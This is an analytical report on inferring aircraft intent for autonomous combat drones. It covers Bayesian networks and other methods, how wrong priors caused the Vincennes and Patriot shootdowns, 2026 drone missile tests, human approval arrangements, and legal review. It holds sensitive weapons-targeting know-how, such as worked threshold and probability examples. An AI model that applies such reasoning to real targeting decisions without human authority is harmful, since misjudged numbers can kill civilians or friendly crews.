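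Even two studies with the same labels could get different results if their datasets contain different proportions of each label. If 95% of the tracks in a dataset are non-hostile, a program that always answers "non-hostile" is 95% accurate but never detects an attack. The Madras dataset has equal numbers of bombers and airliners. Suppose a classifier choosing between those two types answers "bomber" for 80% of bombers and 15% of airliners. In that dataset, 84% of the aircraft it calls bombers are bombers. In airspace with 50 airliners for every bomber, the figure falls to 10%, although the classifier's error rates for each type are the same.

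A method can do well against aircraft that follow fixed waypoints, as in the 2024 *Drones* simulations, but fail against pilots who react. A fair comparison would test every method on the same tracks, including some tactics that none of the designers had seen, and would score calibration and the consequences of each kind of mistake as well as accuracy. Secrecy about real tactics makes such a dataset difficult to publish.

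Until one exists, the methods are easier to compare by what they require and what their outputs mean:

| Method | What it needs first | What its output means | With an unfamiliar aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBN | Probability tables | Probability of each listed intent | Still divides 1 among the list |
| Fuzzy rules | Rules and definitions of words | How well the rules fit | May fit every rule poorly |
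| Evidential network | Rules with confidence ranges | Belief, with a remainder for ignorance | Can leave belief uncommitted |
| LSTM | Many tracks | A predicted label or position | Extrapolates, often without warning |

The first three methods are easier to inspect than a neural network, but not necessarily better calibrated. A readable table can still contain a pilot's overconfident guess. Testers can check a neural network's calibration on labelled tracks without understanding its internal calculations, and with enough representative data it might well be more accurate than the other methods. The DBN's "none of these" value can make it behave more like an evidential network, but somebody still has to estimate how an aircraft with an unlisted intent would fly.

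### Combining the methods

These differences are a good reason to use each method for the part of the problem that suits it. A neural network can learn to recognise manoeuvres or aircraft types from simulated or recorded tracks, which are much easier to obtain than examples of enemy intent. A DBN can then treat the network's output as an observation, with a conditional probability table that records how often the classifier confuses one type with another. The DBN adds information the classifier lacks, such as how common bombers are in this airspace and how missions change over time. In the example with 50 airliners for every bomber, if the classifier's output is "bomber", the DBN would give a 10% probability that the aircraft is a bomber, instead of 84%.

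The DBN's probabilities could also replace the predicted position in the reinforcement learning system, so the UAV would respond differently to a patrol and an assault that look the same for the next second. Designers could test whether this helps by running the system with and without the probabilities, as Fu and Yang did with their prediction.

The connection between the classifier and the DBN limits how reliable a hybrid can be. If engineers measure the classifier's error rates on simulated tracks, the DBN will give its output too much weight when real aircraft fly differently. The classifier may also assign high confidence to its label for a decoy unlike anything in its training data, and the DBN will weigh that label as usual unless the designers have added a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

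## How reliance on expert knowledge can produce a wrong attack decision

Even a hybrid of a neural network and a DBN needs experts to supply the priors and many of the conditional probabilities. If those numbers are wrong, the network can lead a UCAV to attack the wrong aircraft even when the sensor readings are accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

### One fighter, three probabilities

Suppose a UCAV observes a fighter approaching at medium relative velocity and medium relative height. The tables in *The Situation Assessment of UAVs Based on an Improved Whale Optimization* give these likelihoods:

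| Observation | Patrol | Reconnaissance | Jamming | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Medium relative velocity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Medium relative height | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Approaching | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0060 | 0.0056 | 0.0192 | 0.1688 |

With equal priors, the probability of assault is 0.1688 divided by the sum of the four products, or 0.846.

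Equal priors are hard to defend if most aircraft in the area are on patrol. With a prior of 0.85 for patrol and 0.05 for each other intent, the same observations give assault a probability of 0.571. If the experts also put the share of patrols flown by fighters at 40% instead of 10%, the probability of assault falls to 0.281 and patrol becomes the most likely intent, at 0.678. The higher share is plausible because, in the mission that Li and colleagues simulated, the fighter begins by escorting the early-warning aircraft, so half of the aircraft on patrol are fighters.

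The decision might change even when the observations stay the same. In the earlier utility example, with a 70% chance of advantage and a penalty of 50 for attacking the wrong aircraft, attacking was the best choice above a probability of about 0.74. The UCAV would therefore attack with the first set of numbers and defend with the other two.

### An airliner and two friendly aircraft

Official inquiries into the shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003 describe similar mistakes. People and fixed software rules made the identifications, not a DBN, but the identifications still depended on prior expectations and on beliefs about how hostile aircraft behave.

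On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, which had about 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and US ships had been warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Then an operator briefly saw a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left.

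Shortly before the captain fired, a member of the crew began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that it climbed throughout. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit an expected story. Bayes' rule does not account for this distortion, because in the rule the prior affects only how people interpret an observation, not what they observe.

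During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the aircraft's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew, so the battery received no reply to its query. The operators had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

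The US and British governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a ministerial statement to the British Parliament, Caplin (2004) also blamed the Patriot software's broad classification criteria and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. In a Bayesian network, the first explanation would correspond to a missing observation and the second to a badly built conditional probability table. Repairing the transponder would have saved this Tornado, but the same criteria would still have applied to the next aircraft with a fault.

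### Expecting the wrong mix of aircraft

The investigation of the Vincennes lists eight F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas in the eight days before the shootdown, and ten civilian flights scheduled from there on 3 July alone. On those figures, about one departure in eleven would have been an F-14. The battle was a good reason to raise that estimate, because Iranian fighters had taken off during fighting in April. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable. But a warning of attack does not reduce the number of airliners, and people can easily forget them when every briefing is about fighters.

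The imbalance over Iraq was much greater. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. If a system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, 41 of its 50 alarms would be false. Even with one mistake in 10,000 flights, almost a third of its alarms would be false. These figures show how accurate a classifier must be when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, but they can't serve directly as a prior for the Tornado, because the software mistook it for a different kind of missile.

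Sensitivity analysis can show how much a decision depends on a doubtful prior. For the approaching fighter, assault stays more likely than not until the prior for patrol exceeds 0.89, assuming the other three intents share the remaining probability equally.

Designers often vary one number at a time, which would be misleading here. Raising only the prior for patrol to 0.85 leaves the probability of assault at 0.571, and raising only the share of patrols flown by fighters leaves it at 0.776. Assault is still the most probable explanation in both tests, but making the two changes together reduces its probability to 0.281. Li and colleagues' network has 75 independent probabilities, which form 2,775 pairs and 67,525 groups of three. A computer can test all of these combinations, but the designer still has to find out which values are correct, including how often fighters fly patrols.

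### An aircraft that is not on the list

Li and colleagues' network has only military aircraft types, so it would divide all the probability among them even if the aircraft were an airliner. Suppose an airliner with a large radar cross-section is flying at low altitude and medium speed. It is approaching the UCAV at medium relative velocity and medium relative height, and the UCAV has detected no radar emissions from it. With equal priors, the network's tables give probabilities of 0.52 for jamming, 0.21 for patrol, 0.20 for assault and 0.07 for reconnaissance.

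Adding an "unknown" intent gives only limited protection against a wrong decision. If the designer gives it the same prior as the other four intents and makes every observation equally likely under it, its posterior is only 0.18, and jamming is still the most likely intent at 0.42. Because the unknown intent spreads its probability evenly over all observations, any listed intent that happens to fit them fairly well gets a higher posterior. Airliners are common enough to need their own entry, with probabilities taken from air traffic records. The unknown intent then covers only the cases nobody anticipated, and its posterior will probably be too low in those cases.

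The decision rule also has to treat "unknown" differently from "hostile". The crew of the Vincennes first labeled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in an endorsement of the investigation that the mistaken F-14 identification was not critical, because without it the aircraft would have kept its original label and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label did as much harm as the misread code. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, gave more weight to the crew's errors and thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

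### Experts who learned the same doctrine

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reach their judgments independently. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They had similar training and used the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent assessments would have been. An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

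If a network's designers had consulted only these officers, perhaps nobody would have asked how a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would look to the battery. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers or officers from another service might have raised that question.

Including a dissenter helps little if the organiser then averages the experts' estimates. Suppose four of five experts think that fighters fly 10% of patrols, and the fifth says 40%. The average is 16%. With the prior of 0.85 for patrol, this gives assault a probability of 0.473, which matches no expert's view. Running the network once for each expert gives 0.571 four times and 0.281 once, so the commander can see what the disagreement is about. This does not show who is right, and a panel can always find someone to dispute any number.

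One officer on the Vincennes did dissent, jumping up to tell the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. Two crew members on another US warship, the Sides, recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian airliner, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. That captain's reasons included the lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and how far from the Sides the aircraft would pass. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Vincennes, because the aircraft was flying almost straight at it. But the evidence clearly allowed more than one reading, and the Vincennes's crew had only minutes to consider the alternative.

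### Knowledge that has gone out of date

The Patriot system's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the Defense Science Board found it a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The system's classification criteria were very broad because their designers had drawn on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. However, narrower criteria work only while intelligence about the enemy's weapons is complete.

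A network can revise its probability tables as new records arrive, but it revises an expert's estimate slowly if the designer gave that estimate a lot of weight. Suppose the designer entered the estimate that fighters fly 10% of patrols as if it came from 20 flights, and the adversary has since raised the share to 40%. After 20 more patrols, eight of them by fighters, the estimate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. After 100 new patrols at the same 40% share, it is 35%. Discounting old records speeds up the revision, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to a few unusual flights.

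The new records must also be correct. Less than half an hour after the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and the regional command's next report confirmed this. A learning program that used those reports would have counted the airliner as a correctly identified fighter and rated the next airliner from Bandar Abbas as slightly more dangerous. Command learned later that day that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. A military aircraft that was merely on patrol has no public timetable, so a mistaken attack on one would not be revealed in this way.

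Updating also helps only if someone acts on the results. According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted transponder system that Patriot batteries used to recognise friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Those exercises were evidence that a missing reply is only a weak sign of an enemy.

### An enemy that looks harmless

An adversary may imitate harmless behaviour, and experts who know this will make the network give such behaviour less weight as evidence, but they can reduce the weight too much. Suppose that one unknown aircraft in ten is an attacker and that 95% of harmless aircraft transmit a valid civilian code. If experts think that 5% of attackers would transmit one too, receiving the code lowers the probability of attack from 0.1 to 0.006. If they think that half of attackers would, it falls only to 0.055. If a warning has also raised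 the prior to 0.5, the probability after receiving the code is 0.34, so an ordinary airliner looks like a serious threat.

Crowe's defence of the captain follows this reasoning. The airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout its flight and stayed within a recognised air corridor. Crowe replied that an attacker might do both to confuse its target. That is possible, but if the experts assume that attackers always imitate airliners, nothing an airliner does can show that it is harmless. Crowe also gave the example of Iranian fighters that threatened US forces in April and transmitted no code at all. A civilian code would then be some evidence against an attack, although one day's flying is a small sample.

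The airliner's silence was also ambiguous. The Vincennes warned it repeatedly by radio, and the captain took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency because the crew was busy with air traffic control during take-off. An expert who had flown airliners could have explained that silence during a climb is common.

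When the evidence fits both an attacker and a harmless aircraft, the network can withhold its recommendation until better evidence arrives. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence found that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the operators were right to think that a real missile would leave them little time, and the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

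The plan was to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but the captain of the Vincennes held fire until it was about 10 miles away because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Waiting did not clarify the situation because the crew's reports were getting worse. Waiting can also be disastrous when the threat is real. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another US warship, the Stark, in 1987, and the navy's revised rules stressed that captains did not have to let an enemy fire first.

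Waiting is less risky for a UCAV than for a crewed aircraft because nobody is aboard. Unless it is defending other people, it could move away and continue observing. A rule for abstaining therefore needs a default action as well as a threshold. If the default is to attack when time runs out, abstaining only delays a wrong attack.

### Precise numbers from weak estimates

Someone who sees only "assault: 0.846" on a display can't tell that other plausible inputs would have produced 0.281. The three decimal places make the number look like a measurement, although it is based on several people's impressions of how patrols behave.

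On the Vincennes, an operator attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large display after a transponder code appeared momentarily. The symbol did not show that the code had never reappeared, or that the ship's main system had recorded only the civilian code. Within about three minutes, the warnings on the military distress frequency went from addressing an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to an "Iranian fighter", then an "Iranian F-14". Each listener heard the conclusion but not the weak evidence behind it. Three other people on watch agreed with the crew member who reported that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

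Designers can preserve the uncertainty in expert estimates by entering ranges instead of single values. If the prior for patrol ranges from 0.25 to 0.85, with the rest divided equally, and fighters fly between 10% and 40% of patrols, the probability of assault lies between 0.281 and 0.846. The attack threshold of 0.74 falls inside that range, so these estimates can't justify an attack, however accurate the sensors are.

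Experts also supply the ranges. The overconfidence that Friedman measured among security officials would make the ranges too narrow, and a cautious panel could make them so wide that the network never reaches a decision. A range doesn't show which of its values are more likely. The upper end here comes from equal priors, which few people familiar with the area would accept, so a commander might reasonably look more closely at the lower end.

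### Doubts among Chinese defence researchers

Much of the research on DBNs for UCAVs comes from China, where defence specialists have written openly about the data problem. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, whose writers included military officers, defence industry engineers and academics.

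Some pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades and lacked combat data for training AI. Exercises provided some data, but without the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on it might behave differently in a real war. The navy's Dalian academy described military records that existed only on paper. Even a war might not solve the problem, because deception and confusion make it hard to label what happened in a battle. An analyst who can't tell whether an aircraft was attacking or pretending to attack can't label its intent correctly in a training example.

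They also doubted that the resulting systems would be trustworthy. They worried about algorithms that nobody can explain, errors when conditions change, and attacks on friendly forces or civilians. Some argued that no test programme could cover every situation an autonomous weapon might encounter.

Several of the proposed solutions still rely on experts. Some writers recommended Bayesian methods that learn from small samples, and others wanted to combine data with human knowledge in a form that machines can use. This is sensible when data is scarce, but the experts' experience has the same gap, since a pilot who has flown only exercises can report only how opponents behave in exercises.

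Bresnick cautions that these are perceptions and may not match the actual state of Chinese technology. Many of the writers had no access to secret work, and censorship may have removed some views. Bresnick chose the 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such doubts are. They also don't describe Chinese systems after 2022. The data problem persists elsewhere, since the Madras researchers still relied on generated tracks in 2026.

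### Whether a network reduces subjectivity

Cao, Zhang and Wang claimed in 2010 that their DBN made situation assessment less subjective. Li and colleagues make a similar claim for Bayesian networks in general. They criticise the analytic hierarchy process, which ranks options by experts' judgements of relative importance, for depending too much on human experience, and argue that learning from data reduces this dependence.

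A network avoids one kind of subjectivity because it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same evidence, even during a battle. The expectation of an attack would not have made it misread a climbing aircraft's altitude. Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if the ship's computer system had been his only source of information.

But the priors and tables still depend on the experts' judgement. Two teams could build networks from the same graph, one giving a fighter a probability of 0.846 and the other giving the same fighter 0.281, and both networks would be consistent. The match between simulation and theory that Cao and colleagues reported doesn't test those judgements, so it would be fairer to call the method "more consistent" than "less subjective".

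A better defence of expert-built networks is that other people can check the numbers. A reviewer who knows that fighters often escort patrols can find the entry of 0.1, change it to 0.4 and see the effect immediately. The Vincennes investigators could reconstruct, second by second, which buttons the operators had pressed, but they needed a psychiatrist and a physiologist to suggest what the crew had been expecting. The Patriot's criteria were easier to examine because engineers had programmed them explicitly. The British board could identify them as too broad and say what they should have been based on.

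Learned models also depend on human choices, which are often harder to see. People decide which tracks to simulate, how to label them and how heavily to penalise each kind of error. A neural network trained on equal numbers of bombers and airliners in effect has a prior of 0.5 for each, even if nobody stated it.

The ability to check a number helps only if someone checks it before the weapon is in use. The British board examined the Patriot's criteria only after two men had died. The transponder problem had been visible in exercises for years, and the Defense Science Board remained puzzled that a lasting fix had never attracted enough support.

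## Flight programmes in 2026 and human authority over weapons

The crews on the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries misread the evidence, but they could have held fire. Whether a person will still be able to stop a UCAV from firing has become a practical question, because uncrewed aircraft have fired air-to-air missiles in several tests since December 2025.

### Missile shots

In July 2026 the US Air Force fired a missile from one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) for the first time. CCAs are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, mainly for air-to-air combat. The manufacturer, Anduril, says its software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*).

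The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls the missile live, but Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that an Air Force spokesperson called it inert. Both descriptions could be right if the launch was real and the missile had no explosive warhead.

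A person therefore ordered the attack, and software carried it out. Nobody had to work out the other aircraft's intent, because the track was already a target when the software received it.

The second type of CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). The Air Force had ordered both types into production in June and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

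Turkey and Australia have tested uncrewed aircraft against physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a jet-powered one. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* (2025) calls the Australian mission "fully autonomous", but that label doesn't establish whether a person approved the shot. The MQ-28 was working with a crewed fighter and a crewed early-warning aircraft, so people were available to approve it. Testers know what a target drone is before take-off, so hitting one is no evidence that software can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

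### Flying without firing

DARPA (2026) describes an F-16 in which an AI agent controls the flight while a pilot in the cockpit monitors it and can take over with a switch. The test covered only flying, with no weapon or target. The next phase will test several AI agents in combat beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about performance and trustworthiness in that kind of combat.

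*Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports Shield AI's claim that its Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October 2026. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) adds that the aircraft carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The claim concerns manoeuvres and does not establish that software chose a target or decided to fire, and aircraft can practise such tactics against simulated opponents.

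An earlier US Navy test did use simulated opponents. NAVAIR (2026), the navy's aviation command, describes target drones that defended patrol areas under the direction of a virtual F/A-18. A person had set the drones' task in advance. When simulated aircraft entered the areas, software controlled the drones' response according to their mission orders.

Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four CCAs are taking part in their largest test so far. This is probably Emerald Flag, which the Air Force scheduled for December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it wouldn't discuss its plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would release only limited details afterwards. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how much the software decides or how realistic its opponents are.

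None of these flights is evidence for or against DBNs, because a formation looks the same from outside whichever model estimates the opponent's intent, or if no model does.

### Three ways to share the decision

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White as saying that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

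Whether the two statements are compatible depends largely on what "parameters" means. They are compatible if the pilot selects one aircraft and the software then handles the launch, but they conflict if the pilot specifies only an area and a type of aircraft, because the software would then choose the target.

There are three basic arrangements, and an estimate of intent has a different role in each:

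| Arrangement | What the intent estimate does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Advises the person | No attack |
| A person supervises and can stop an attack | Triggers the attack | The attack goes ahead |
| The aircraft attacks within limits set beforehand | Selects targets inside the limits | The attack goes ahead |

Under the first arrangement, the estimate may also determine what the approver sees. If the display shows only aircraft with a probability of assault above 0.5, the approver can refuse a wrong attack but cannot notice an assault the network has missed.

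Supervision depends on having enough time to assess each attack. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds per attack and the software starts one every 15 seconds, the software starts 240 in an hour and the supervisor can assess at most 180. At least 60 go ahead unexamined, even though the supervisor formally had the authority to stop every one.

A commander who sets limits beforehand makes the judgement before any particular aircraft appears. If the commander permits attacks on anything in a certain area with a probability of assault above 0.94, they are also approving the tables used to calculate that probability, probably without having seen them. The mix of aircraft may also change after the commander sets the limits. If an airport reopens during the mission, a prior that was reasonable at take-off may be badly wrong an hour later.

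### What an approver adds

The value of human approval, which looks like the safest arrangement, depends on what the approver knows. An approver who sees only "assault: 0.846" can do little more than compare the number with a threshold, which software could do faster.

The 0.846 probability of assault assumes equal priors for patrol, reconnaissance, jamming and assault. An approver may know that 85% of the aircraft in this area are on patrol, but can't correct the estimate without knowing how the remaining 0.154 is divided among the other intents. If the display also showed the priors and the probabilities of patrol (0.030), reconnaissance (0.028) and jamming (0.096), software could use the approver's knowledge to set new priors of 85% for patrol and 5% for each other intent, which would lower the probability of assault to 0.571.

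Evidence that the network has not used, such as a camera image or a call to air traffic control, is even more valuable. Suppose the network wrongly recommends attacking 5% of harmless aircraft. An approver who always agrees leaves the rate of wrong attacks at 5%, while one who has separate evidence and wrongly agrees with one in ten of those recommendations reduces it to 0.5%.

The Patriot operators were close to the second case, since the army had trained them to trust the system and they had about a minute to decide. A CCA's operator may be just as busy. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a fighter pilot who gave a CCA high-level directives from the cockpit. A pilot who is also flying a fighter would have little attention left for checking where a probability came from.

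Testers can measure how well human approvers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator and counting how many the approvers refuse. The result will probably be too favourable, because people who expect planted errors look harder for them than a tired crew would. If approvers still accept nearly all the planted errors, their approval is a weak safeguard.

### What governments require

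The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review most autonomous systems before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

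A CCA that fires only at an aircraft its pilot has picked out would be semi-autonomous under the directive, which bars such a system from selecting new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator. The Air Force's promise that a human will decide every weapon release is stricter than the directive, so the service could relax the promise without a change to the directive.

China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. It divides them into "unacceptable" systems, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable system:

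- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and extends its capabilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five to be prohibited, as the wording suggests, the prohibition would cover very little. A UCAV using a DBN with fixed, expert-written tables would fall outside it, even if the aircraft attacked without approval and had lost its radio link, because such a network does not learn during a mission.

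An international agreement may eventually settle some of these definitions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. The talks place no new restriction on any aircraft until governments adopt an agreement.

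### Why one threshold can't settle the law

The laws of war already apply to a UCAV. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to take precautions to spare the latter. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts the duty to distinguish as customary law, which binds every state.

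The principle of distinction requires forces to tell military targets from civilian ones, and an intent network does not directly do this. In a war, an enemy fighter is normally a lawful target even if the network correctly infers that it is only patrolling. An airliner is normally not a lawful target, even if it is flying straight at a warship and appears to be attacking. Intent matters more when forces may fire only in self-defence, because the justification is then an imminent attack. A system therefore needs a separate estimate of whether the object is military, as well as information about which rules of engagement apply.

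The precautions required of an attacker depend on what else the attacker could do. For attacks on land targets, Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. For operations at sea and in the air, it requires them to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Suppose the probability that an aircraft is military is 0.95. If another five seconds of radar data would probably settle whether it is, and nobody is in danger, firing at once is hard to defend as reasonable. If a missile from that aircraft could hit a crewed fighter within those five seconds, a probability of 0.95 might be enough to justify firing.

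The possible harm also matters. A mistake destroys some equipment if the remaining 0.05 represents a small surveillance drone, but it kills about 290 people if it represents an airliner like Flight 655. Even a perfectly calibrated system that attacked only above 0.95 could be wrong in one attack out of 20. A commander may still find a threshold useful as a minimum below which the aircraft never fires, but exceeding it does not show that an attack is lawful.

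### The argument over delegation

The best argument for letting the aircraft decide is speed. A missile averaging one kilometre per second covers 60 km in a minute. If a human takes 20 seconds to approve an attack, a third of that minute has gone, and the opponent may have fired first.

The other main argument for letting a UCAV attack without human approval is that it may lose communications. If every attack needs approval, an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the radio link. This problem motivated the 2010 Wuxi paper on DBNs.

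Both arguments are much stronger for defence than for attack. Jamming a missile's radar or turning away seldom kills anyone, so the software can do either immediately without approval. Holding fire also puts less at risk when nobody is aboard the aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that CCAs have met a goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which averages about $83 million, so losing a CCA would cost roughly $28 million. That is a lot of money, but losing it is different in kind from killing the people aboard an airliner.

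This reasoning is weaker when the UCAV is protecting a crewed fighter, which is one purpose of CCAs, because a pilot might die if the UCAV holds fire. Delegating authority in that situation is easier to defend if the commander only allows attacks on aircraft that have fired or are guiding a missile, because these actions are better evidence of an attack than a turn towards the UCAV.

If the UCAV switched to delegated authority whenever the link failed, enemy interference or a broken radio would be enough to let the software kill without approval. The UCAV would also lose reports from other aircraft and ground stations, so it would gain this authority just when its information got worse.

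A fleet of 150 aircraft with the same probability tables would also make the same mistake in the same circumstances, while 150 pilots would probably make different decisions. Operators could correct the software on every aircraft at once, but only if someone reports the fault and the fleet is still in contact.

Finally, delegation makes it harder to say who is responsible. If a UCAV attacks an escort on patrol because its table puts fighters' share of patrols at 10%, the fault might lie with the expert who supplied the number, the engineer who entered it or the commander who set the limits. Human approval makes responsibility clearer, but blaming the approver can be unfair if they saw only the network's output and had seconds to respond.

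### What reviewers could demand

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon's use would break international law, and the US directive requires realistic testing. Neither specifies how to examine a probability table, so reviewers of a network built by experts would have to ask for more specific evidence.

They could start by recording where every number came from. For the share of patrols flown by fighters, the record would include the value, 10%, its plausible range, who supplied it and when, and what it was based on. This example comes from a published network, where the basis would be "assumed for a simulation". A reviewer who saw that entry beside many of the numbers would know that the network was not ready to control a weapon.

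Sensitivity results would show which of these numbers matter most. For the approaching fighter in the earlier example, with an attack threshold of about 0.74, the following limits show how the share of patrols flown by fighters affects the decision:

| Prior for patrol | The UCAV attacks if fighters fly |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Less than about 60% of patrols |
| 0.85 | Less than about 3.5% of patrols |

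The 10% entry could be badly wrong without changing the decision if the priors are equal, but with the more realistic prior it is already too high for an attack. Reviewers should therefore ask for results that vary several numbers together, and for the values at which the chosen action changes.

People outside the design team should run the tests, preferably pilots who haven't seen the tables and are free to invent tactics. The tests should include airliners, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and missions not on the network's list. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly attacks fewer than one harmless aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters with harmless aircraft and no wrong attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to encounters like those in the test.

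Every change to the tables should create a new version, with a record of who approved it and which tests the engineers repeated. This is especially important if the network learns from new data, since the aircraft may no longer carry the version that passed the review. A safe policy would be to collect data during missions but change the tables only on the ground, after testing.

The aircraft should also log what it observed in each time slice, the resulting probabilities, the version of the tables and the action it recommended. If a person approved the attack, the log should include what the display showed and how long the person had to decide. Storage is not an obstacle, because an hour of flight at one slice per second and 20 numbers per slice produces 72,000 numbers, less than a megabyte. An exact filter always produces the same probabilities from the same observations and tables, so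 investigators could replay the encounter, change the disputed number and find out whether the UCAV would still have fired.
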